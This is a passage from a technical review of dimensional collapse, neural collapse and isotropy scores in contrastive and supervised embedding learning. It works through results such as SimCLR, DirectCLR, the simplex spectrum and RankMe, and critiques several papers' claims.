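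$\Sigma_0$ measures how different inputs vary, and $\Sigma_1$ measures how views of the same input vary. The collapse then happens in three steps:

1. Repulsion between inputs strengthens the network's response to directions in which inputs differ. Attraction between views weakens its response to directions in which views differ.
2. If $\Sigma_0-\Sigma_1$ stays fixed, the response along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\mu$ is multiplied by $e^{\mu t}$ after time $t$.
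3. If augmentation outweighs the data in that direction, $\mu$ is negative and the response shrinks towards zero. With $\mu=-1$, only 0.7% of it remains at $t=5$.

Jing and colleagues simulated a layer with 16 inputs and 16 outputs. The data varied equally in all directions, while the noise affected only eight of them. When the noise was strong enough, some singular values of the weight matrix vanished, and the embeddings lost the corresponding dimensions. The effect should be weaker in a layer with many more inputs than outputs, because the layer could lose some input directions and still fill every output dimension from the others.

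Strong noise alone does not make a direction collapse when both views are noisy, as they are in SimCLR. Suppose that images have variance $s$ along some direction and each view adds independent noise of variance $a$. Along that direction, the average squared distance is $2a$ between two views of one image and $2s+2a$ between views of different images. If the loss weighted every pair equally, the direction would not shrink, because the second average is never smaller than the first. Collapse therefore depends on the extra weight that the loss gives to close neighbours. With $s=1$ and $a=2$, the averages are 4 for views of one image and 6 for different images, so the direction grows under equal weighting. If the heavily weighted neighbours have only half the average squared distance, 6 falls to 3, which is less than 4, and the direction shrinks.

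The proof also keeps $\Sigma_0-\Sigma_1$ fixed, although it depends on the weights $\alpha_{ij}$, which change as the embeddings move. Jing and colleagues still expect strong augmentation to cause collapse in nonlinear networks, but what counts as strong would depend on more than the variances, including the network's capacity.

### Why small singular values fall behind

The second model shows that dimensions can collapse even if the data outweigh the augmentation in every direction. It has two linear layers, $z=W_2W_1x$, and its behaviour depends on how they interact.

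Training keeps the matrix $W_1W_1^\top-W_2^\top W_2$ constant. As both layers grow, this constant difference becomes negligible compared with the two products, so the products become nearly equal. If the singular values are distinct, the output directions of the first layer then line up with the input directions of the second. Each singular value $p$ of the first layer now acts together with one singular value $q$ of the second:

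$$\frac{dp}{dt}=g\,p\,q^2,\qquad \frac{dq}{dt}=g\,q\,p^2 .$$

The number $g$ is positive and measures how much the data outweigh the augmentation along that direction. A large pair grows much faster than a small one, even when both have the same $g$.

Suppose one pair starts at $p=q=1$ and another at $p=q=0.5$. By the time both values in the first pair have grown to 10, those in the second have grown only to 0.58. For isotropic inputs, the variance of the embeddings along each direction is $(pq)^2$, so the ratio of the two variances has risen from 16 to about 90,000. In a single layer, where $dp/dt=g\,p$, the ratio would have stayed at 4.

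Jing and colleagues saw the same pattern in simulations with two 16-by-16 layers, where the lowest few singular values stayed far below the rest. Adding more layers produced more collapsed dimensions, and adding a standard nonlinearity (ReLU) between the layers made little difference. This effect is called implicit regularisation, because gradient descent on several layers favours solutions that use few dimensions even though no term in the loss rewards them for it.

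The small singular values in this model never shrink, but the large ones outgrow them, and a direction with 1/90,000 of the largest variance looks empty on most plots. The model also omits the scaling to unit length that keeps real embeddings from growing without limit. Both mechanisms are plausible causes of SimCLR's empty directions, but these experiments do not show how much each contributes in a network trained on ImageNet.

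### Large learning rates

The derivations above assume very small training steps. Li, Nguyen and Pimentel-Alarcón (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Orthonormal Prototypes*, argue that overly large steps can also cause collapse. They first prove that the gradient of InfoNCE is zero if all embeddings are identical or lie on one line through the origin. This is because turning one of these vectors slightly does not change its cosines with the others to first order.

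Li and colleagues call the collapsed state, in which all embeddings are identical, a local optimum, but the repulsive part of the loss is at its maximum there. A small disturbance would normally let the embeddings move apart, so something in training must bring them to this state and keep them there.

Contrastive objectives may fail to spread embeddings across all directions because repulsion can overshoot. When embeddings share a direction, the objective pushes them all away from it. A small step shortens their mean vector, but a larger one carries the whole group past the origin and reverses the mean. If the step is large enough, the reversed mean is longer than the original. Once the vectors are scaled back to unit length, they all point in nearly the same direction again.

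In one test, Li and colleagues placed 50 random points in 50 dimensions, with the two views of each input already merged, and ran gradient descent on InfoNCE at a temperature of 0.1. The points spread out at learning rates of 0.01 and 0.1 but collapsed to one dimension at a rate of 1. Li and colleagues also derived an upper bound on the length of the points' mean vector after one step. The bound is proportional to $|1-2\eta/\tau|$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\tau$ is the temperature. This factor is 0.8, 1 and 19 for the three rates.

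The bound gives a range of learning rates, centred on $\tau/2$, within which the mean cannot grow. They conclude that training outside this range inevitably collapses, but an upper bound cannot prove that, because outside the range it allows the mean to grow without guaranteeing that it will. The rates also apply to points that move freely. In a network, the learning rate applies to the weights, so a rate of 1 in the simulation is not comparable to a rate of 1 in SimCLR.

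The evidence for real networks is indirect. The researchers trained models on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet with learning rates from 0.1 to 10, and the accuracy of models trained with the standard losses dropped sharply at 10. They attribute the drop to collapse, but other failures at high learning rates would also lower accuracy. Their account also predicts collapse to a single line or point, so it fits a failed training run better than it fits Jing and colleagues' SimCLR model, which lost only some of its dimensions.

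### What the projector changes

Users keep the encoder's output $h$, so it matters to them whether $h$ collapses along with the projector's output $z$. Jing and colleagues compared SimCLR models trained with and without a projector and plotted the singular values of their 2,048-dimensional encoder outputs. The encoder's output collapsed along many directions when the model was trained without a projector, but not when it was trained with one.

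Their theory suggests that a linear projector can be very simple. Because adjacent layers align during training, the encoder's last layer can learn any rotation the projector would have needed, so a diagonal matrix should be enough. Since training drives the projector towards low rank anyway, it might as well start there. They tested both ideas by training SimCLR on ImageNet with different projectors and fitting a linear classifier to the encoder's output:

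| Projector | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 51.5% |
| Linear, restricted to rotations and reflections | 52.2% |
| Linear, diagonal, trained | 60.2% |
| Linear, trained | 61.1% |
| Linear, low rank, fixed | 62.3% |
| Linear, low rank and diagonal, fixed (DirectCLR) | 62.7% |
| Two layers, nonlinear, trained | 66.5% |

A rotation, which discards nothing, barely improves accuracy. A fixed low-rank matrix, which keeps part of the encoder's output from reaching the loss, raises it by almost 11 points. This suggests that a linear projector helps by restricting the loss to part of $h$, so that the rest can retain information the loss would otherwise remove.

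DirectCLR applies this idea without a separate projector, sending only the first $d_0$ coordinates of $h$ to InfoNCE. InfoNCE still trains the other coordinates indirectly, because the encoder has a residual connection that adds the input of its last block to that block's output. The gradient from the first $d_0$ coordinates passes back through the block, which mixes the coordinates, so it reaches every part of the block's input. The residual connection then adds that input to all 2,048 outputs.

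Two further tests support this interpretation. A classifier that used only the coordinates included in the loss reached 47.9%, compared with 62.7% for the full vector. When the loss used a new random selection of coordinates at every step, so that none was left out for long, accuracy fell to 43.0%. But Jing and colleagues caution that their theory does not explain why a nonlinear projector works, and DirectCLR relies on the encoder's last block to act as a nonlinear projector. Training with a nonlinear projector also gave the highest accuracy, by nearly four points.

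Manna, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of the Projector in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, studied which layer loses rank. They trained SimCLR on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, with and without a projector, and compared the spectra of the encoder's last two stages. Without a projector, the last stage collapsed on all three datasets, while the spectrum of the stage before it hardly changed. With a projector, the very small eigenvalues appeared in the projector's last layer instead. Most of the collapse seems to occur in whichever layer feeds the loss, so a projector protects the encoder by feeding the loss in its place.

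One proposed remedy is to penalise the distance between $WW^\top$ and the identity matrix, where $W$ is the weight matrix of the last layer. An earlier method, WeRank, applies the same kind of penalty to every layer.

| Accuracy (%) | No penalty | Last layer only | Every layer (WeRank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100, no projector | 45.82 | 46.82 | 44.68 |
| CIFAR-100, no projector | 52.8 | 53.1 | 52.6 |
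| CIFAR-100, with projector | 56.3 | 57.5 | 56.8 |
| CIFAR-10, no projector | 84.5 | 85.1 | 84.9 |
| CIFAR-10, with projector | 86.1 | 86.3 | 86.5 |

The last-layer penalty helped in every row, but by 1.2 points at most, and the paper does not report how much results vary between runs. These gains, including the 1 point on ImageNet-100, are too small to support the claim in the paper's subtitle that the rank of the last layer largely determines the quality of the representation. The penalty is also not designed to produce isotropy. If a linear layer satisfies $WW^\top=I$ exactly, the eigenvalues of its output covariance lie between the smallest and largest eigenvalues of its input covariance. The layer therefore cannot remove all variance from an output direction by itself, but it passes on much of the unevenness in its input.

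Another of their experiments helps explain DirectCLR. They trained an encoder with 512 outputs and no projector, and fixed some of the outputs at zero. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 49.4% with 312 outputs at zero and 52.5% with 32 at zero, compared with 52.8% for the ordinary encoder. DirectCLR, which keeps all the outputs but applies the loss to only some of them, reached 53.2%. The benefit therefore came from keeping the coordinates outside the loss available to the user, since applying the loss to fewer coordinates did not help by itself.

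Manna and colleagues also plotted the covariance matrices of the projector's outputs and found large entries on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere. They take this as a sign that InfoNCE removes correlations between coordinates. It is only weak evidence of an even spread, because many small correlations can add up to a large effect. For example, the partial set fills only 32 of 128 dimensions, but after a random rotation the typical correlation between two of its coordinates is about 0.15, so a plot of its covariance matrix would look nearly diagonal.

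### Training without negatives

If repulsion between images helps keep embeddings from collapsing into fewer dimensions, methods without negatives should be more prone to this collapse. SimSiam, one such method, trains a network to predict the embedding of one view from another, and avoids complete collapse mainly by blocking the gradient through one of the two branches. Li, Efros and Pathak (2022), in *Understanding Collapse in Non-Contrastive Siamese Representation Learning*, trained SimSiam on different fractions of ImageNet with ResNet-18, a small encoder with 512 outputs. Roughly the smallest 80 singular values of the encoder's output fell to zero with 5% of the images or more, but there was no collapse with 1%. Collapse therefore appeared when the network was small relative to the data.

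Here the collapse reached the encoder's output even though SimSiam has a projector. In Jing and colleagues' experiment, a projector kept SimCLR's encoder from collapsing, but they used ResNet-50, a larger network. SimSiam also does much better with ResNet-50, reaching a linear-classifier accuracy of 68.1%, compared with 30.0% with ResNet-18. Comparing the two experiments therefore cannot separate the effect of negatives from the effect of network size. BYOL, which also lacks negatives, did not show the same sharp drop in accuracy with the smaller network, so a lack of repulsion does not always cause this failure.

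### Text models

Contrastive training can also leave much of the embedding space underused in large text models. While working on *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (2026), one of its authors used IsoScore to measure the embeddings of Qwen3-Embedding-8B, an eight-billion-parameter text model with 4,096-dimensional outputs. The embeddings were strongly anisotropic, although the model had trained on nearly 200 million examples. Because IsoScore ignores the mean, this anisotropy can't be explained by a shared direction that pulls the embeddings into a narrow cone.

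But in 4,096 dimensions, even a score of 0.05 would correspond to a participation ratio of about 206. The score also cannot show whether the other directions have no variance or only a little.

The result also doesn't show that contrastive training made the embeddings anisotropic. The model began as a language model, and language models often have a few coordinates with very large variance. Contrastive training may even have made the embeddings more isotropic, as SimCSE did with BERT, while still leaving them far from isotropic.

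The same author then tested whether a direct penalty could spread text embeddings further, by adding SIGReg to the contrastive training of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. SIGReg's target is a variance of 1 in every direction, but unit-length embeddings in $d$ dimensions have an average variance of at most $1/d$, so the author first multiplied the embeddings by $\sqrt d$. A model trained this way in batches of 64 had more isotropic embeddings than one trained without SIGReg in batches of 2,048. InfoNCE alone had therefore not spread the embeddings as evenly as possible, but the model trained with SIGReg scored slightly lower on MTEB, a large collection of text-embedding tasks.

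### How far the ideal optimum describes trained networks

Training stops short of the optimum partly because filling the last few directions barely lowers the loss. The repulsive part of the loss is roughly $1/(2\tau^2\mathrm{PR})$ for centred embeddings, so at a temperature of 0.1, going from 32 to 60 evenly filled dimensions lowers the loss by about 0.7. Going from 100 to 128 also adds 28 dimensions but lowers it by only 0.11. At a temperature of 0.5, the second reduction shrinks to about 0.004. A slight drop in agreement between views can easily outweigh such a small reduction, and gradient descent is slowest to change the small singular values that would have to grow.

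Repulsion therefore pushes the vectors that enter the loss toward the ideal optimum, but training does not necessarily end there. InfoNCE usually prevents complete collapse and can make a spectrum flatter, yet SimCLR's outputs still had empty directions after a standard training run. The optimum does not predict how the encoder's output is distributed. A projector can keep that output from collapsing, but the evidence shows only that more directions carry variance, not that they carry equal amounts.

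## Do supervised objectives concentrate embeddings, and is that a fault?

Supervised training concentrates embeddings. At the optimum of either supervised loss, each class shrinks to a point, so the embeddings of $K$ classes vary in only $K-1$ directions. Whether they then count as anisotropic depends on how many dimensions are available, and whether the concentration does harm depends on what the embeddings are for.

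### Neural collapse

People usually keep training an image classifier after it gets every training image right, because the cross-entropy loss is still above zero. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied what happens to the embeddings in this last phase. They trained 480 networks on seven image datasets, using three architectures and many learning rates, and kept the learning rate with the best final test error for each pair of architecture and dataset. In the layer just before the classifier they found four changes, which together they call neural collapse:

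1. The variance within each class shrinks towards zero, relative to the variance between classes.
2. The class means, measured from the overall mean, become equally long and equally far apart. The cosine between any two approaches $-1/(K-1)$, so they form a regular simplex.
3. The classifier's weight vectors line up with the class means.
4. The classifier ends up choosing the class whose mean is nearest.

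The first change is class collapse, and the second concerns the positions of the collapsed classes. Papyan and colleagues prove that the other two changes follow from these for standard linear classifiers.

Test accuracy rose in 18 of the 21 pairs between the point of near-zero training error and the end of training, with a median gain of 0.35 points. The largest drop was on ImageNet, where DenseNet fell from 65.04% to 62.38%. This is mild evidence that neural collapse is harmless for the training task, but not good evidence that it causes the gains. The learning rates were chosen by final test error, which favours the last epoch, and longer training changes other things too.

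### Why both supervised losses lead to a simplex

Graf and colleagues' proof that a simplex is optimal for both supervised losses assumes that the classes are equally large, that $K\le d+1$ so that a regular simplex fits into the space, and that the network is flexible enough to place each embedding anywhere. For cross-entropy, the proof also requires limits on the length of the embeddings and the size of the classifier's weights, because otherwise the loss could always fall further as the vectors grew.

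Cross-entropy collapses classes because, if the classifier's weights are fixed, the loss for an input depends only on its embedding and its label, so inputs with the same label have the same best embedding. The simplex then comes from the symmetry between classes, since placing a class closer to one of the others than to another does not lower the loss.

Supervised contrastive loss is harder to analyse because it compares embeddings within a batch. The best arrangement depends on which labels are in the batch, so no arrangement is best for every batch. Graf and colleagues group the terms of the loss by how many times a label occurs in the batch and apply Jensen's inequality to each group. This gives a lower bound on the total loss, which the loss reaches only if the embeddings of each class collapse to a single point and these points form a regular simplex.

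They also trained ResNet-18, which has 512-dimensional embeddings, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Supervised contrastive loss produced tighter classes and more evenly spaced class means than cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10, though, the class means were closer together than the corners of a simplex. ResNet-18's final step replaces negative numbers with zero, so no two embeddings can be more than 90° apart, while the corners of a ten-corner simplex are about 96° apart.

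This limit affects the spectrum less than it seems. If ten class means have the same length and are perpendicular to each other, subtracting their overall mean turns them into a regular simplex. Computing the covariance matrix already subtracts that mean, so perpendicular and simplex class means give spectra of the same shape.

### The spectrum of a simplex

Suppose $K$ equally large classes have collapsed to points $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_K$ of length $\rho$ that form a regular simplex around the origin. The covariance matrix is

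$$C=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mu_k\mu_k^\top .$$

Its non-zero eigenvalues are the same as those of the $K\times K$ matrix of dot products $\mu_j\cdot\mu_k/K$. This matrix has $\rho^2/K$ on the diagonal and $-\rho^2/(K(K-1))$ everywhere else. Each row adds up to zero, so the vector of ones has eigenvalue 0. Every vector perpendicular to it has the eigenvalue

$$\frac{\rho^2}{K}+\frac{\rho^2}{K(K-1)}=\frac{\rho^2}{K-1}.$$

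The spectrum therefore has $K-1$ equal values followed by $d-K+1$ zeros. The participation ratio and both versions of the effective rank equal $K-1$. *Matrix Information Theory for Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) gives the same value for the effective rank of the matrix of dot products. IsoScore is $(K-2)/(d-1)$.

| Classes | Dimensions | Participation ratio | IsoScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 512 | 1 | 0 |
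| 10 | 512 | 9 | 0.016 |
| 100 | 512 | 99 | 0.19 |
| 513 | 512 | 512 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 2,048 | 999 | 0.49 |

The ten classes in the second row are as far apart as they can be on a sphere of any dimension. The score suggests severe dimensional collapse, but it is low only because nine directions are enough to separate ten points this far. All five rows have the same defect, total class collapse, but their scores range from 0 to 1.

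In practice some variance remains within classes. Let $b$ be the share of the total variance that lies between the class means, and suppose the rest is even across all $d$ dimensions. Then

$$\frac1{\mathrm{PR}}=\frac{b^2}{K-1}+\frac{1-b^2}{d}.$$

With ten classes in 512 dimensions, the participation ratio is 11 at $b=0.9$, 34 at $b=0.5$ and 328 at $b=0.1$. Even when half the variance is within classes, the participation ratio is only a fifteenth of its maximum, because the other half lies in the nine directions between the class means.

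Some researchers think that using only $K-1$ directions wastes embedding space. Li, Nguyen and Pimentel-Alarcón (2024), in *Preventing Collapse in Contrastive Learning with Orthonormal Prototypes (CLOP)*, object that a simplex lies in a hyperplane and makes classes harder to tell apart. They give each class a fixed target vector, perpendicular to all the others, and add a penalty that pulls labelled embeddings towards their class's target. They also use "neural collapse" for any loss of dimensions, whereas *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) keeps the term for the class structure, which it describes as often beneficial.

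The targets span $K$ dimensions when measured from the origin. Subtracting the mean leaves $K-1$ dimensions with equal variance in each, so the penalty does not change the shape of the covariance spectrum. It also pulls each class towards a single point. The penalty did help when batches were small. On CIFAR-100, supervised contrastive loss reached about the same accuracy with the penalty and batches of 32 as without the penalty and batches of 2,048. Fixed targets could explain that gain, because they keep the classes apart even when a batch contains few of them.

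### Spectra measured on the same data

The simplex is a limit, so it does not establish how concentrated supervised embeddings are in practice. In *Dense Feature Learning via Linear Structure Preservation in Medical Data*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared training objectives on health records, clinical notes and combinations of the two. They used the same encoder architecture and data splits for every objective, and computed effective rank from the covariance matrix.

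| Objective | Effective rank | Condition number |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy with labels | 38.2 | 214.7 |
| Contrastive | 47.9 | 168.4 |
| Masked reconstruction | 51.6 | 142.3 |
| Dense feature learning | 86.4 | 61.2 |

The supervised embeddings were the most concentrated, as the theory predicts, but contrastive training raised the effective rank by only a quarter. Neither set was close to full class collapse or to isotropy. The condition number would be infinite if the classes had fully collapsed and there were fewer classes than dimensions, and it would be 1 if the embeddings were isotropic. The last row shows Zhang and colleagues' own method, which includes a penalty equal to $1/\mathrm{PR}-1/d$, so its high rank is expected.

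This is weak evidence for a general rule. The table has one figure per objective for three kinds of data, and the covariance formula does not subtract the mean. A direction shared by the embeddings would therefore lower the effective rank, so part of the gap between the first two rows could come from a difference in means.

Elmoznino and Bonner (2024), in *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*, measured many more networks, though they did not set out to compare objectives. They estimated the effective dimensionality of 568 layers from supervised, self-supervised and untrained networks, using the same 10,000 ImageNet photographs. Trained networks had higher dimensionality than untrained ones, and it tended to rise with depth, so training does not simply remove dimensions layer by layer. ImageNet's 1,000 labels may be part of the reason,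 since embeddings could span up to 999 dimensions even under complete class collapse.

Contrastive training without labels can also compress classes. *Matrix Information Theory for Self-Supervised Learning* tracks the effective rank within classes and the effective rank of the class means during training. The rank of the class means rose for SimCLR, BYOL and Barlow Twins. The rank within classes kept growing for BYOL and Barlow Twins but fell steadily for SimCLR, the only one of the three that pushes unrelated images apart. Supervised and contrastive embeddings therefore differ in how much they compress classes.

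### Do clusters and isotropy conflict?

Mickus and Attieh go further and claim that isotropy is incompatible with clusters and with linear classification. They measure clustering with the silhouette score. For each point, this is the average distance to the nearest other cluster minus the average distance to the point's own cluster, divided by the larger of the two distances. A score near 1 means the clusters are tight and well separated.

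Their argument has three steps:

1. A high silhouette score requires large distances between points with different labels and small distances between points with the same label.
2. A high IsoScore requires large distances between all points.
3. Points with the same label cannot be both near each other and far apart, so the two scores conflict unless every point has its own label.

The mistake is in the second step. Let $V$ be the vector of variances along the principal components, which are the eigenvalues of $C$. IsoScore rises with the cosine between $V$ and a vector of ones:

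$$\cos(\mathbf 1,V)=\frac{\sum_k V_k}{\sqrt d\,\|V\|}.$$

Mickus and Attieh keep the cosine's numerator and drop $\|V\|$, as they acknowledge in their limitations section. The numerator is the total variance, which is half the average squared distance between pairs, so it measures how large the cloud is, not how evenly it spreads. Doubling every embedding multiplies the numerator by four but leaves the cosine unchanged. With the denominator restored, the squared cosine is exactly $\mathrm{PR}/d$, which does not require points with the same label to be far apart.

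Three clusters in a plane are enough for a counterexample. Three equally spaced points on the unit circle are isotropic, with $C=\tfrac12I$. Replacing each point with a round cluster centred on it, with a standard deviation of 0.05, raises both variances to 0.5025, so IsoScore is 1. The silhouette score is about 0.95.

Training can produce this arrangement. Graf and colleagues placed 300 random points in a plane, gave them three labels, and minimised each supervised loss by moving the points directly. Both runs ended with the classes at the corners of an equilateral triangle.

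The remaining conflict depends on the number of classes. When the number of classes $K$ is at most the embedding dimension $d$, the IsoScore of collapsed classes cannot exceed $(K-2)/(d-1)$. This limit disappears when there are at least $d+1$ classes.

Isotropic embeddings can be linearly separable with fewer than $d+1$ classes. For example, suppose two equally large classes in 384 dimensions are centred at 0.99 and −0.99 on one axis, with a standard deviation of 0.14 along that axis and 1 along every other. The combined variance is 1 in every direction, so the cloud is isotropic. A linear classifier can separate the classes almost perfectly because their centres are 14 standard deviations apart. The silhouette score is only about 0.003 because the other 383 dimensions dominate the distances. With few classes, isotropy can therefore rule out tight clusters and still allow accurate linear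 classification.

### The four experiments

Mickus and Attieh tested their claim by optimising embeddings for classification and recording IsoScore and the silhouette score after each of 1,000 updates. They changed the embeddings directly, together with a linear classifier, without updating the network that had produced them. The table gives the correlation between the two scores during training, averaged over five runs.

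| Task | Starting embeddings | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative film reviews | Sentence-BERT | −0.808 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | Sentence-BERT | −0.878 |
| Parts of speech | word2vec | −0.947 |
| Broad categories of meaning | word2vec | −0.978 |

IsoScore fell as the silhouette score rose in all four cases, with rank correlations below −0.998. Mickus and Attieh found the same pattern in 24 further combinations of three models and eight language tasks, where no correlation was weaker than −0.838.

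These results fit the counting argument and the general claim equally well. The film reviews have two labels in 384 dimensions, so full collapse would bring IsoScore to 0, and the eight extra tasks have two or three labels each. An experiment with more labels than dimensions could distinguish the two explanations, and Graf and colleagues' three classes in a plane are a small example. The strength of the correlations adds little evidence, because any two quantities that move steadily in opposite directions during training have a rank correlation near −1.

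The experiments do support the narrower prediction that optimising for a task lowers isotropy when the task has far fewer labels than the embedding has dimensions. Mickus and Attieh did not test the embeddings on new data, and they note that enforcing isotropy might still be useful for stopping embeddings from becoming tied to one set of labels.

### When concentration costs something

Concentrated embeddings work well for the task that supplied the labels. In *Probabilistic Variational Contrastive Learning*, Jeong, Kim and Hero (2025) trained ResNet-18 with 128-dimensional embeddings on several datasets and fitted a linear classifier to each. Supervised contrastive loss reached 93.60% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 78.42% for SimCLR, and 70.79% on CIFAR-100, against 49.56%. The labels account for much of this advantage, but the concentration they cause evidently did not cancel it.

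Jeong and colleagues also replaced each embedding with a small probability distribution and added a penalty that pulls it towards covering the sphere evenly. The penalty flattened SimCLR's spectrum and raised its accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 5 points. With supervised contrastive loss, it raised accuracy by 0.9 points on CIFAR-100 but lowered it by 9.3 points on Tiny-ImageNet. This suggests that spreading is less useful when labels already determine the arrangement, though it is not a clean test of isotropy because the penalty acts on the distribution for each image.

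Concentration becomes a problem when a later task needs distinctions that were missing from the training labels. Suppose a network learned 20 broad categories, each containing five equally common kinds of object. If every category has collapsed to a single point, a classifier that receives only the embeddings can be at most 20% accurate on the finer labels, because it has to guess among the five kinds. Adding dimensions or whitening the embeddings would not recover the lost information.

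Real networks seldom lose all variation within a class, partly because collapse on the training images need not carry over to new ones. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 collapsed its training images but not its test images. It also describes settings where more collapse on the training set went with worse performance on test images from the same source and on transfer to other tasks. This conflicts with a simple reading of Papyan and colleagues' accuracy gains, in which more collapse makes a network better, so collapse on the training set is a poor guide to whether embeddings are good or bad.

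### How to prevent class collapse

One remedy is to mix the two contrastive losses, so that labels pull each class together while the comparison between individual images keeps its members apart. Lee and colleagues analysed the combination

$$L=(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{supervised}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{unlabelled}},$$

where the second loss treats only views of the same image as matches. With $\alpha=0$ the optimum is a simplex with one corner per class. With $\alpha=1$ it is a much larger simplex with one corner per image. Lee and colleagues prove that for any $\alpha$ in between, the optimum lies on a single path that joins these two arrangements. This reduces the problem to finding the right point on the path.

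They find that classes do not collapse at the optimum if and only if

$$\alpha>\frac{Kn-1+E}{Kn-n+nE},\qquad E=\exp\left(\frac{K}{(K-1)\,\tau}\right),$$

where $n$ is the number of images per class and $\tau$ is the temperature. The proof assumes equally large classes, unit-length embeddings and at least $Kn-1$ dimensions. With ten classes and many images per class, $\alpha$ must exceed 0.549 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.804 at 0.9. A lower temperature makes collapse easier to avoid, because it concentrates the repulsion on the nearest neighbours, and those are mostly members of the same class.

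When $n$ is large, the conditions for the optimum also give a simple formula for the variance that remains within classes:

$$1-\tau\left(1-\frac1K\right)\ln\left(1+\frac{K(1-\alpha)}{\alpha}\right),$$

or zero if this is negative. For ten classes, $\alpha=0.5$ and $\tau=0.1$, it comes to 0.78 out of a total variance of 1.

Lee and colleagues checked the theory on 200 free points in 100 dimensions, where the within-class variance matched the predictions over a range of $\alpha$ and $\tau$. It also matched for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, although the network's 128-dimensional output was too small for the proof to apply. For the network, they set $n$ to the number of images per class in a batch, because the loss never compares images from different batches.

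They then trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet-100 at a temperature of 0.1, fitted linear classifiers for 11 other image datasets, and averaged the accuracy across all 11.

| $\alpha$ | Variance within classes | Average accuracy | Dogs | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.014 | 68.00% | 62.04% | 57.98% |
| 0.2 | 0.021 | 68.16% | 62.10% | 59.26% |
| 0.5 | 0.133 | 69.06% | 62.78% | 60.36% |
| 0.8 | 0.325 | 68.36% | 60.73% | 62.72% |
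| 1 | 0.830 | 63.06% | 46.19% | 62.02% |

The variance within classes at $\alpha=0.5$ is far below the 0.54 that the large-$n$ formula gives for 100 classes, possibly because the batches are small. With five images per class in a batch, the threshold for $\alpha$ rises to 0.203, and the predicted variances at 0.5, 0.8 and 1 are 0.11, 0.22 and 0.80. These predictions are close to the measured pattern, including the near-collapse at 0.2. This suggests that the condition should be applied using the number of images per class in a batch, not in the whole dataset.

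A moderate amount of variance within classes gave the best average performance, but the nearly collapsed network was only about one point behind. Training without labels lowered the average by six points. The best setting also differed between datasets. Performance on the dog dataset fell sharply without labels, while performance on the food dataset was highest at $\alpha=0.8$, perhaps because the ImageNet-100 labels capture few of the differences between dishes. In a separate test, Lee and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 and transferred to CIFAR-100, where the fully collapsed embeddings performed worst.

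The penalty for near-collapse on ImageNet-100 was small, probably because Lee and colleagues measured variance at the projector's output but fitted the classifiers to the encoder's output, which can keep details that the projector removes.

An isotropy score would have been a poor guide to these results. If the projector's outputs have zero mean and within-class variance is spread evenly across the 128 dimensions, the formula for partly collapsed classes gives a participation ratio of about 100 at $\alpha=0$, 105 at 0.5 and 127 at 1. IsoScore would rise from 0.78 to 0.99 as within-class variance grew about 60-fold, and the network with the highest score would have the worst average accuracy.

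## Does an isotropy score predict how well embeddings work?

The evidence supports using isotropy scores to detect failing training runs. The scores can also help researchers choose between runs of the same method, although a related score that ignores isotropy usually does better. Researchers also use isotropy scores to compare different models, but they are unreliable for this purpose.

### An alarm during training

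A JEPA needs a separate check for collapse because constant embeddings are easy to predict, so its loss can be low even when it has learned nothing useful. De Melo Costa and colleagues found this failure when they trained JEPAs on tables of data. Averaged over one group of runs on two datasets, the standard version ended with a loss of 0.000, an effective rank of 4.2 and an accuracy of 28.2%. A modified version had a higher loss, 0.457, but also a higher effective rank, 12.5, and a higher accuracy, 43.3%.

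On one of these datasets they also varied how much of the input to hide and the initial size of the predictor's weights. The effective rank started at about 7 in every group of runs. It fell to between 4.5 and 4.9 where training failed, with an accuracy of 46.4%, and rose to between about 17 and 27 where training succeeded, with accuracies of 67% to 73%. A falling rank was therefore a clear sign of failure, but the rank was less useful for comparing successful runs, since accuracy was 72.9% at a rank of 25.3 and 72.5% at 27.5.

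Effective rank also depends on the data used to compute it. In *The JEPA Paradox in Language*, Dinh and Vo (2026) trained a JEPA to predict the embeddings of masked words. Its effective rank on validation sentences settled near 4.66, jumped briefly at step 9,340, then fell to 1.57. On training sentences, the rank rose to about 500 out of 1,024, which would have looked like a great improvement. A similar model trained on more text classified film reviews with 50.0% accuracy, no better than guessing, while BERT reached 81.9% on the same test.

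The rank gave little warning of the failure, because the text model's validation rank beforehand was close to the 4.7 to 4.85 that an image JEPA reached in normal training. An estimate of how much information the visible words contain about the masked embeddings was more useful, because it levelled off early in the text model and kept rising in the image model. The validation loss also jumped at step 9,340, so the rank was not the only sign of the failure.

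No single threshold would work for all these models. The tabular JEPA had failed at an effective rank of about 4.7, while the image JEPA trained normally at about the same value, partly because the two papers compute effective rank from different matrices. An alarm should compare a run's score with its earlier scores, always measured on the same held-out inputs.

### RankMe

Researchers who train without labels usually still need some labels to choose hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training, such as the temperature or learning rate. In *RankMe*, Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) proposed choosing the run with the highest effective rank instead. They compute this rank from the singular values of the embedding matrix, which contains the projector's outputs for 25,600 training images. If several values of a setting tie for the highest rank, they take the first.

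Their justification starts from linear prediction. A linear map cannot raise the rank of its input, so its predictions span no more dimensions than the embeddings do. For example, the labels of ten equally large classes vary evenly in nine dimensions. If the embeddings vary in only four, a linear model leaves at least 5/9 of the label variance unexplained.

This argument has two gaps. It concerns squared error, but a classifier only has to give the correct class the highest score. For example, a linear classifier can separate ten classes evenly spaced around a circle in two dimensions. The argument also uses the ordinary rank, which counts a direction with almost no variance the same as any other. A low effective rank therefore does not by itself limit accuracy, so the evidence for RankMe has to come from experiments.

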